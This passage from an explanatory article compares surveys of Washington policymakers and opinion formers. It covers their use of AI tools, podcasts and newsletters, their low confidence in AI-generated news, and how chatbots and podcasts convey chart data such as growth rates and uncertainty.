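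Axios describes the respondents as federal policymakers and senior staff. Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) adds that they included "key opinion formers", who may not hold office. The survey ran from February 3 to April 20, 2026. The 27% is the share who said AI informs their views on topics in general, so it doesn't show how many get their AI trend data from a chatbot.

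Other surveys of Washington insiders have mixed results. Agility PR's *2026 Media Habits Report* (2026) puts daily AI use at 96% in its headline, far above Penta's six in ten, so the result must depend heavily on whom a pollster counts as an insider and how the question is worded. The report also finds that Democrats favor news sites and Republicans favor newsletters. In a survey by the polling company Victory Phones, covered by Columbia Gorge News, half of the respondents said that podcasts rival or exceed traditional media in influence. Only 4% were highly confident in the accuracy of AI-generated news and policy information, although 67% of Washington organizations used AI tools.

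Podcasts describe charts in words, and chatbot summaries usually reduce them to a sentence or two. For officials who rely on either, the choice between a linear and a logarithmic axis matters less than whether the description gives a doubling time or a monthly growth rate, and whether it includes the uncertainty range.
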